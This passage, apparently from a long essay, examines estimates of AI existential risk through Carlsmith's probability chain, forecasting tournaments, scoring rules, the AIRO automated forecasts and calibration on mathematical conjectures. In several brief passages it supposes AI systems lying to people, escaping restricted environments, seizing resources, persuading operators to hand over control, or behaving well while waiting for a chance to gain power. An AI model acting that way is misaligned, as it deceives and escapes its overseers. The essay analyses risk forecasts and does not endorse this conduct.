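| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
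| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

With his own figures, the product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

So he arrives at about 5%. No single change in the table moves this estimate by more than 1.3 percentage points, but the changes multiply. If every step is ten points lower, the result is 1.6%. If every step is ten points higher, with the last one at 100%, the result is 12.7%, nearly eight times the lower figure.

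Carlsmith tried wider ranges and got results from about 1% to 40%. He says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he has in mind. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. That increase required only modest changes, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps would give 12%.

The inputs to this multiplication are judgements. Carlsmith based the 65% on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on expert opinion and on investigations at his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He writes that he hadn't thought very much about the 95%. He offers the numbers mainly to communicate his views and help people disagree productively.

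Carlsmith's model seems useful for finding where people disagree. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. He could also say why they differed, because he was more optimistic about possible remedies. Two people who had given only their final estimates, 3% and 5%, would first have had to find out where they disagreed.

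### Ways a chain can mislead

Carlsmith discusses three possible sources of error in multiplying steps, all of which would tend to make his estimate too low. One is that people find it hard to estimate a step's probability as if they had learned that the earlier steps happened. Suppose a researcher thinks that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of three steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance if control is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken separately, each step has a probability of 45%, and multiplying the three gives about 9%. But if the first step happens, control is probably hard, so the later steps become more likely. The correct probability of all three steps is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.1³, or about 26%.

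The American forecaster Nate Silver may have made this mistake in 2015, when he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver described six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. titotal thinks the most likely error was ignoring the connections between the stages.

Another problem is that people may be reluctant to give any step a very high probability. If someone never goes above 90%, multiplying her probabilities for six steps that she is practically sure of gives only 53%, and multiplying twelve gives 28%. Finally, catastrophe could happen by a route outside the list. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

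In comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also defends splitting a claim into steps, replying that leaving it whole can hide how many things it requires. His report includes a version with only three steps, 65% × 35% × 20%, which again comes to about 5%. He recognises that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking about the six steps and tried to make the two versions consistent.

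*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects instead that the model covers how people could avoid a catastrophe but not how they could reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. Suppose that reaching such a state takes five achievements, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of achieving all five is then only 33%. Failure would not always mean catastrophe, but a long chain of steps now makes safety look improbable, rather than catastrophe. Someone with coherent probabilities would get the same answer from both chains after accounting for outcomes between success and catastrophe, so trying both is a good way to find mistakes.

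The estimate also depends on how people's answers are combined. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* adapted Carlsmith's steps to ask about out-of-control AI, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence and setting no deadline. Forty-two people answered. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, close to the 23.2% average of the same people's direct estimates of the overall risk.

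The author then picked one answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. Their geometric mean, an average that gives very small values a lot of influence, was 1.6%. A single answer of 2% keeps the product at or below 2%, because no other answer can be above 100%.

The author concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. That could be true even if 1.6% is the wrong credence. If someone gives equal chances to a world with a 1% risk and a world with a 35% risk, her credence in catastrophe is the ordinary average, 18%. The simulation chooses the answer to each step independently, so the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the average answers, and the simulation gives no reason to abandon 18.7%. Choosing independently is also questionable, because it can combine an optimist's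 answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to the next.

### What people say when they argue about it

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to improve people's judgements by having them exchange arguments. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how, in 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They went through four stages of discussion and had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to similar answers.

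They didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Too close to 0 to read from the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts differed even more among themselves, despite their knowledge of AI. Their upper quartile was 48 times their lower one, so a quarter of them gave estimates at least 48 times as high as those of another quarter.

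The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the gap between experts and superforecasters was widest for AI and narrowest for nuclear war. For extinction from any cause, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This suggests that part of a person's p(doom) comes from a general view of how fragile humanity is rather than anything specific to AI.

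The participants also wrote down their reasons, which, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, didn't come from quantitative models, especially when they considered what would happen after someone built powerful AI. Instead, they told stories in which AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In another story, AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Such stories can be reasons for concern or reassurance, but they don't explain why someone wrote 3% and not 0.3%.

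Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and were unlikely to be corrected by an embarrassing result. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were.

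Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one said he had waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten his own reasoning by the time it came. Another wanted calls because he couldn't remember ever changing his mind in a slow written discussion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer people to argue with.

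A smaller project suggests that the format does not explain everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

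One such difference, which a reader of the tournament announcement mentioned, is whether to trust an argument about the details of AI or the general record of similar predictions. Carlsmith makes a detailed argument but suspects that detailed visions of the future like his are usually wrong. Suppose two people agree that the detailed argument points to 20% and the general record to 0.1%. If one gives the argument 90% of the weight and the other gives it 5%, they arrive at 18% and 1.1%, and they could discuss AI for months without changing those weights.

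Estimates also depend on who is asked. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common. Carlsmith notes that most of the people he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for being worried about it. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that such selection raises published estimates across the field. Other factors may lower estimates, and titotal mentions people's tendency to assume that the future will resemble the present.

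Later surveys, such as AI Impacts' latest round and the 2026 study of 272 experts, also relied on people's judgements. They added respondents and questions, but neither provided a model for deciding which judgements to believe.

### Two percent, or one in 30 million

The same people can give very different numbers when they are asked the question differently. titotal quotes an experiment in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

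In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their estimates in the form "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, with the AI estimate down by a factor of 600,000.

titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of a number that someone has just seen to pull their estimate towards it. Percentages might have an effect of their own, because people mostly use them for events with a chance of at least 1%. But the experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much either contributed. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about this, and one suggested a test in which people would answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing more ordinary events, such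 as a die landing on 5.

An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, expected the effect to be smaller for the tournament's participants. Most of the experts already had opinions about the risks, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader pointed out that a much smaller effect would still matter. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because it didn't include superforecasters.

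titotal describes another way to get a number that is far too high. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might give a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Being unsure of a probability is compatible with being sure that it is small. Of course, a person who thinks the arguments for AI catastrophe are good has a reason to give more than 1% that the volcano guesser lacks.

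### Do all the routes fail?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction. An inductive estimate uses past frequencies, but they think there is no suitable reference class. A deductive estimate follows from a trusted model of how the world works. In their example, Sherlock Holmes gives a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and the only thing Holmes doesn't know is which bust contains it.

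Nobody understands the development of AI well enough to deduce the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers have estimated how much computing advanced AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption weak, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI. The remaining estimates are subjective. Narayanan and Kapoor think these still need an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling them subjective only lets forecasters avoid explaining that basis.

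If a researcher's 10% estimate of AI catastrophe is more than a whim, it must come from things she has observed or worked out, so her judgement isn't a separate source of evidence. But it can combine several weak considerations, none of which would justify a number alone. Gowers is almost certain that Goldbach's conjecture is true because of the cases already checked, the random model of the primes and his sense of which mathematical surprises need explaining. Although no formula combines these into a probability, it would be strange to call his confidence baseless.

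Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". If so, even a poor reference class should give an estimate a little support. A forecaster may also have a good basis for her estimates that she can't explain. If she keeps predicting elections correctly, she is probably drawing on something real. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, but they doubt that we can learn anything about AI extinction from such a record.

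One of their other arguments applies too widely. They argue that a forecaster is guessing when she allows for the possibility that her model is wrong, as she must, because no model can supply the probability of its own failure. The same reasoning applies to asteroid forecasts and to Goldbach's conjecture, where nearly all the remaining doubt comes from what the random model leaves out. But the long record of impacts limits how wrong an asteroid model can be, and the tables of prime sums do something similar for Goldbach's conjecture. AI catastrophe has no comparable record, so guesses about model error can change the estimate much more.

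A p(doom) can summarise real, though weak, evidence, so the claim that a subjective estimate merely hides the absence of a basis is too strong. But a stranger with different opinions has no reason to adopt the estimate. In a preface to the October 2026 reissue of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel and considers it extremely valuable. However, like Gold, he and Kapoor object that readers will assume the numbers for AI extinction also come from a validated method.

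### Evidence that doesn't bring people together

Under Bayes' rule, people who start with different credences will usually end up close together if they keep seeing evidence that is much more likely on one hypothesis than on another. A forum essay from 2026 argues that this doesn't happen for unprecedented catastrophes. Its author calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure on the available evidence, and thinks that p(doom) is not canonical. The chance of a particular asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because observations of its path soon outweigh whatever anyone believed beforehand.

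A simplified case shows why. Suppose one theory of AI implies a 50% chance of doom and a rival theory implies 1%. Ana gives the first theory a probability of 90%, and Ben gives it 10%. Ana's credence in doom is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 45%, and Ben's is about 6%. They then watch AI develop for several years. What happens to them depends on how much more likely the first theory made the things they saw:

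| How many times more likely the evidence was on the first theory | Ana's credence in doom | Ben's credence in doom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally likely on both) | 45% | 6% |
| 3 | 48% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The essayist thinks that AI's history so far is close to the first row. Both theories are consistent with better models and no catastrophe, so another year of the same doesn't change Ana's or Ben's estimate. Some evidence could even widen their disagreement. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, Ana might see a dangerous ability, while Ben might see a tool for repairing software.

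The essay also offers an explanation for the starting probabilities. It compares a framework to a programming language, in which a theory that takes a longer program to express gets a lower starting probability. Each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a theory whose program is 10 digits longer starts out 1,024 times less probable. An AI takeover can be described briefly in a framework based on AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, but may need a much longer description in one based on institutions and incentives. The length of a translation between the two frameworks limits how far their probabilities can differ, so the essay doesn't claim that any number is as good as any other.

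One reader replied with a story about intelligent aliens whose planet has never had a meteor strike. If they saw a moon-sized object heading towards them, they could use physics to predict their extinction without any precedent. The essayist agreed, but said the aliens would all accept the same physics, while people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism.

The reader's other objection is harder to answer. People on both sides support their theories with claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is a huge amount of evidence about those subjects. A perfectly patient reasoner might be able to settle the question with what is already available. The essayist replied that only evidence that distinguishes between the theories would help. This follows from Bayes' rule, but it doesn't show that such evidence is missing. The essay derives mathematically what would follow if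 the theories predicted the same observations, but whether they do depends on facts about AI and on the content of the theories.

The tournament gives the essayist some support. Forecasters who were most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. If both sides expect the same near-term events, seeing those events happen won't show which side is right. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had been settled, and the institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, so the results surprised both sides.

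The essayist's remedy is for people with rival theories to agree in advance on an observable event and what it would mean. For example, they might agree that an AI system would have to illegally acquire $100 million of computing power before it could cause doom. They would also have to agree on whether this event should raise or lower their credences.

Carlsmith discusses a similar kind of evidence, which he calls warning shots. If early systems lie to people, break out of restricted environments or gain access to resources without permission, he thinks everyone should become more worried. The absence of such incidents is harder to interpret, because more capable systems should be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice and stop. They might behave well because developers have solved the problem, or because they are waiting for a better opportunity. Ana and Ben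 could therefore agree about what a warning shot would mean and still disagree about what to conclude from several years without one.

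## Whether the numbers can be checked

A single outcome rarely shows whether a forecaster's probability was right or badly wrong. Suppose a researcher gives human extinction by 2036 a 10% chance, her colleague gives it 1%, and humanity survives. She gave survival a 90% chance and he gave it 99%, which is only 1.1 times as high. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should now favour him by only 52% to 48%. To learn more about a forecaster, people have to look at her record on many questions.

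### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things to which she gives 70% happen. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A better forecaster might say 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and also be calibrated. The Brier score gives the first forecaster an average penalty of 0.21 and the second 0.09.

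A forecaster's good record supplies a reference class for a new question. If about a tenth of the events to which she gave 10% have happened, her next 10% forecast belongs to a set with a known frequency, even if nothing like the event itself has ever occurred. The record has to be long, though, because if 100 events each have a 10% chance, anywhere from about 4 to 16 of them could plausibly happen.

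For a forecaster's record to support her answer to a new question, that question must also resemble the old ones in whatever made her good at them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record is no reason to believe her, because skill at predicting elections probably doesn't extend to predicting alien landings.

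### What Tetlock found

Philip Tetlock started from the problem that experts' predictions were often too vague to check. Harford gives the example of a warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which doesn't define a crisis or give a deadline. Tetlock asked experts for probabilities of defined events by stated dates, then waited to see whether they happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 experts who had made about 28,000 forecasts over roughly two decades. On average, their forecasts were little better than guessing and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

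His later work was more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015 he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency organised. Some of their volunteers consistently did much better than the others, and they became the first superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

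This is strong evidence against the view that nobody can usefully assign probabilities to one-off political events. But most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, and in Tetlock's earlier study the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for events about five years away. A forecast of extinction by 2100 covers more than 70 years. The tournament's questions were also about subjects such as elections, wars and prices, which have many precedents.

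Forecasting skill may not carry over even from one part of the AI question to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that some people built good records on AI by extending trends in its capabilities, and that this method works much less well for politics. Nardo's example is Daniel Kokotajlo's set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including the prediction that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Estimating p(doom) requires both kinds of forecast, because the risk depends on what AI can do and on how governments and companies respond.

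### How many questions would expose exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers, the exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable" from a track record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same, but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better score.

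Their calculation uses the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are negative, and closer to 0 is better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.2%, and forecaster F says 0.2% while forecaster G says 1%. If the event doesn't happen, F beats G by ln(0.998 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.008. If it does happen, G beats F by ln 5, or about 1.6. F therefore scores slightly better than G nearly every time, but much worse on the rare occasions when the event happens.

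For an event with a true probability p below 0.01, F's expected lead is:

p ln(p ÷ 0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.99)

This averages about 0.0025 between 0 and 0.01. Only one question in 100 falls in that range, so F's average lead over all the questions is 0.000025. Individual scores vary far more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If F and G each answer N questions, and the questions are different, the gap between their average scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2 ÷ N). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 times as large as this:

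0.000025 = 1.645 × 0.5 × √(2 ÷ N), so N ≈ 2 billion

This is about 20 times Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, because they left out constant factors and wanted only a rough estimate. But nearly all of those 2 billion questions are needed only to make the effect of luck negligible, since F might happen to get questions that are harder to predict than G's.

Giving both forecasters the same questions removes this problem. On 99 questions out of 100 they give the same answer and get the same score, so only the rare events separate them. The standard deviation of the gap on a single question drops from about 0.7 to about 0.005, and the number needed drops to:

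N = (1.645 × 0.005 ÷ 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

This is slightly too low. The formula assumes that the total gap follows a bell curve, but only about five of the rare events would happen among 108,000 questions, and each one can cost F a lot. Allowing for this raises the number to about 140,000. If the questions are only about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,400 are enough. The same calculations for the Brier score give similar results:

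| Questions needed for a 95% chance that F outscores G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | About 100 million each | About 1 trillion each |
| Different questions, with the constants included | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 140,000 | 100,000 |
| Same questions, true probabilities below 1% | 1,400 | 1,000 |

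The figure of 1,400 is plausible. If G were right to give each of 1,400 events a 1% chance, about 14 would happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so only about 7 will, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry mainly about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. If she does this for 300 unrelated events, probably none of them will happen. If 1% had been right each time, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred well-chosen questions could expose the error that Narayanan and Kapoor consider undetectable.

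That is still more questions than most tournaments include. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had 172 on all subjects. A larger difficulty is that we would learn little about the accuracy of anyone's p(doom) unless the 300 events were like AI extinction. Questions about whether particular volcanoes will erupt this month or particular heads of government will die would be easy to write, but a forecaster could do well on them by looking up eruption records and mortality tables. If she gave 1% to hundreds of such events and none happened, that would be a reason to distrust her 10% for AI, but doing well would be only a weak reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about dissimilar questions therefore still holds, but their objection about rare events is much weaker than they claim.

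They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration. Anyone who assigns a probability of 0 to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that she does best by stating the average of her range. Suppose she is 60% sure that the chance of some disaster is one in a million and 40% sure that it is 2%. Her best answer is the average, 0.8%, although she thinks the true chance is probably far lower. If her 60% and 40% were accurate across many such cases, about 0.8% of the disasters would happen, so her answer doesn't exaggerate the risk.

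### Scoring forecasters against one another

Nobody could reward forecasters for correctly predicting extinction, so researchers have tried alternatives such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. If everyone expects the others to work hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to work hard too.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers validated this method in real-world settings that included the effects of Covid-19 policies, and it produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring. The 2022 tournament used it for its long-range questions. But the researchers' defence assumes that forecasters get closer to the truth with more effort and have no better way to guess what others will say. Forecasters could study infection data and earlier outbreaks to predict the effects of a Covid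 policy, and two people who do this carefully will tend to agree because they are looking at the same facts.

For AI extinction, both assumptions are doubtful. Participants' views came no closer together over four months of work in the tournament. And now that its results are published, anyone in a similar tournament can look up the previous medians. A participant who privately believes 10%, but knows that the experts' median was 3%, would probably score best by predicting something near 3%. If everyone does this, the forecasts will converge even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

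A reciprocal score could also reward number theorists for predicting one another's credences in the Langlands conjectures. Most would probably do well by guessing what a few leading specialists think. That would be a good way to find out what the specialists think, but not to check whether they are right.

### Three years after the tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposed tournaments that would hold forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy. The 2022 tournament did this with its short-term questions, and the 38 settled so far covered AI progress, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. If the people who answered these most accurately had also given consistently higher or lower chances of extinction, that would have been a reason to favour their view.

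The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and views on each of the long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were also similarly accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups.

The overall tie conceals larger differences between subjects. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did:

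| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

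These four results are far from independent, since faster general progress in AI would make all of them more likely. If they were independent, they would together be about 65 times as likely on the experts' probabilities as on the superforecasters', but the experts' real advantage is much smaller. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

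The forecasters disagreed about extinction largely because they disagreed about what powerful AI would do, and a gold medal in mathematics is poor evidence about that. A person worried about AI could still take the table as support, because someone who expected slow progress has had to revise one step of the argument for low risk.

Individual superforecasters and experts did much better than educated members of the public, but they failed to beat a program that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Both programs would also do well on questions about human extinction, because those forecasts can be scored only if people survive. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard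 deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the program that extended the trend.

The lack of a correlation is weak evidence that skill and views on extinction are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions, several of them closely related, can't measure individual skill very precisely, so a modest link could have gone unnoticed. The next large group of questions closes in 2030 and will provide more evidence about forecasts five to eight years ahead, but most of the disputed risk is later than that.

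### Forecasting smaller disasters

Another approach is to forecast harms that are severe but small enough for people to survive and count. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models make the forecasts. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) explains that AIRO covers human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, as well as global catastrophes. It measures each harm against thresholds of deaths or equivalent damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Harford puts the low end of the scale at a thousand lives or a billion pounds.

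Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the procedure. Each week, every model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale. AIRO then takes the median of four models. These were the forecasts at launch for a catastrophe in which AI is the immediate cause and at least 10% of the world's population dies, alongside the answers that human experts on the institute's LEAP panel had given to a similar question that spring:

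| Deadline | AIRO's median | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Forecasts at the top of this scale can never be checked directly against events. Even if the annual risk were 0.1%, ten times AIRO's figure for the first year, and stayed the same, it would take about 700 years for a catastrophe to become more likely than not. Forecasts of smaller losses can be checked much sooner. If AIRO proves calibrated for losses of $1 billion, and later for $10 billion and $100 billion, its forecasts for larger losses will deserve more trust.

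This resembles estimating large asteroid impacts from small ones, and both methods work only if the same process produces the small and large events. Criminals who use AI to steal money may cause most of the billion-dollar losses, while a catastrophe might come from AI systems that nobody can control. A perfect record of forecasting cybercrime would then be little evidence that someone can forecast the catastrophe. AIRO's forecasts of misalignment incidents seem more relevant, although a system that causes a small incident is by definition one that people managed to stop.

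The models have some credibility as forecasters. In July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's regularly updated set of questions. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times. But these contests use questions that close soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to learn how the models' success declines on less traditional questions. The models did significantly worse when the institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how one event would affect the chance of another.

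That weakness matters for AIRO, which also estimates how the risks would change if AI improved faster than expected. When each model assumed a level of AI capability that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, but nobody yet knows how much to trust such estimates.

The four models also don't provide four independent opinions. At launch, two were from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts survey question about extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than human researchers gave. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing their training data, including published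 polls.

If the models draw on the same sources, asking more of them adds little independent evidence. AIRO's models may be better informed, since they search for current evidence, and they haven't simply copied the LEAP experts, whose figure for 2050 is a third of theirs. Their estimates also range from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But their searches could lead them to the human estimates that people hoped AIRO would help to check.

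### The record in mathematics

Probabilities for mathematical conjectures should be easier to score, because a proof or a counterexample leaves nothing to interpret. If a person gives each of 1,000 numbers just above a million a 7% chance of being prime, for example, a computer can check them all instantly and will find about 70 primes. But that record would show only that she knows how common primes are. Her credence in Goldbach's conjecture depends on her judgement about whether the primes have some hidden structure, which she can't test a thousand times.

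For famous conjectures, the main difficulty is that people rarely wrote down a credence. The computer scientist William Gasarch came closest to collecting such a record when he polled researchers about P versus NP:

| Year | Share who thought P does not equal NP |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 61% |
| 2012 | 83% |
| 2019 | 88% |

These percentages are shares of respondents, not credences. If every respondent in 2019 had been 88% sure that P does not equal NP, all of them would have given that answer and the poll would have shown 100%. The observed 88% could have come from people who were nearly certain or only just leaning that way. The rise since 2002 may not reflect growing confidence either, because 22 of the 100 respondents in the first poll offered no opinion. Gasarch also asked when the problem would be solved, and those answers are easier to score. For example, respondents who in 2002 expected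 a solution before 2020 were wrong.

Some bets in mathematics have been about whether a proof is correct rather than whether a conjecture is true. In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, announced a proof that P does not equal NP. Scott Aaronson agreed with the conclusion but doubted the proof, and he offered to add $200,000 of his own money if it won the $1 million Clay prize. Other researchers soon found serious flaws in the proof. Aaronson had made a good forecast about the proof, but the outcome did not test his credence that P does not equal NP.

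Sceptics can point to conjectures that stood for decades before being disproved. In 1919 Pólya proposed that up to any number greater than 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958, and the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257. In 1933 Karol Borsuk asked whether every bounded shape in n dimensions can be cut into n + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Sixty years later Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed that some shapes in 1,325 dimensions cannot.

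A list of such failures doesn't show how often mathematicians are wrong. We would also need to know how many other conjectures they believed equally strongly, including those they later proved and those still open.

Even a complete list of settled conjectures could mislead people about how well calibrated mathematicians are. Suppose mathematicians are 95% sure of each of 100 conjectures, and exactly 95 are true. Over the next 50 years they prove 19 of the true ones (20%) and refute 3 of the false ones (60%). The rate is higher for false conjectures because a single counterexample is enough to refute one. Of the 22 settled conjectures, 3 were false, or about 14%. Anyone who looked only at these would conclude that the mathematicians had been overconfident, although their credences were calibrated. If true conjectures were easier to settle than false ones, the mathematicians would look underconfident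 instead.

The most prominent recent conjecture to fail is the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found a grid arrangement that gives slightly more than a fixed multiple of n, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes the mathematician Noga Alon calling it "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry.

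Many specialists had shared Erdős's view, but we can't infer from that how confident they were. His offer of $500 for a solution shows that he thought the problem was hard, but not how sure he was of the answer. The evidence was also much weaker than for Goldbach's conjecture. The best proven upper bound grows like n^(4/3), which for a million points allows about a hundred times as many pairs as points. People believed the conjecture largely because nobody had found a better arrangement, and no random model implied that a counterexample was very unlikely. A careful mathematician could have given 80% to the unit distance conjecture and 99% to Goldbach's, and the disproof would be only mild evidence against her judgement.

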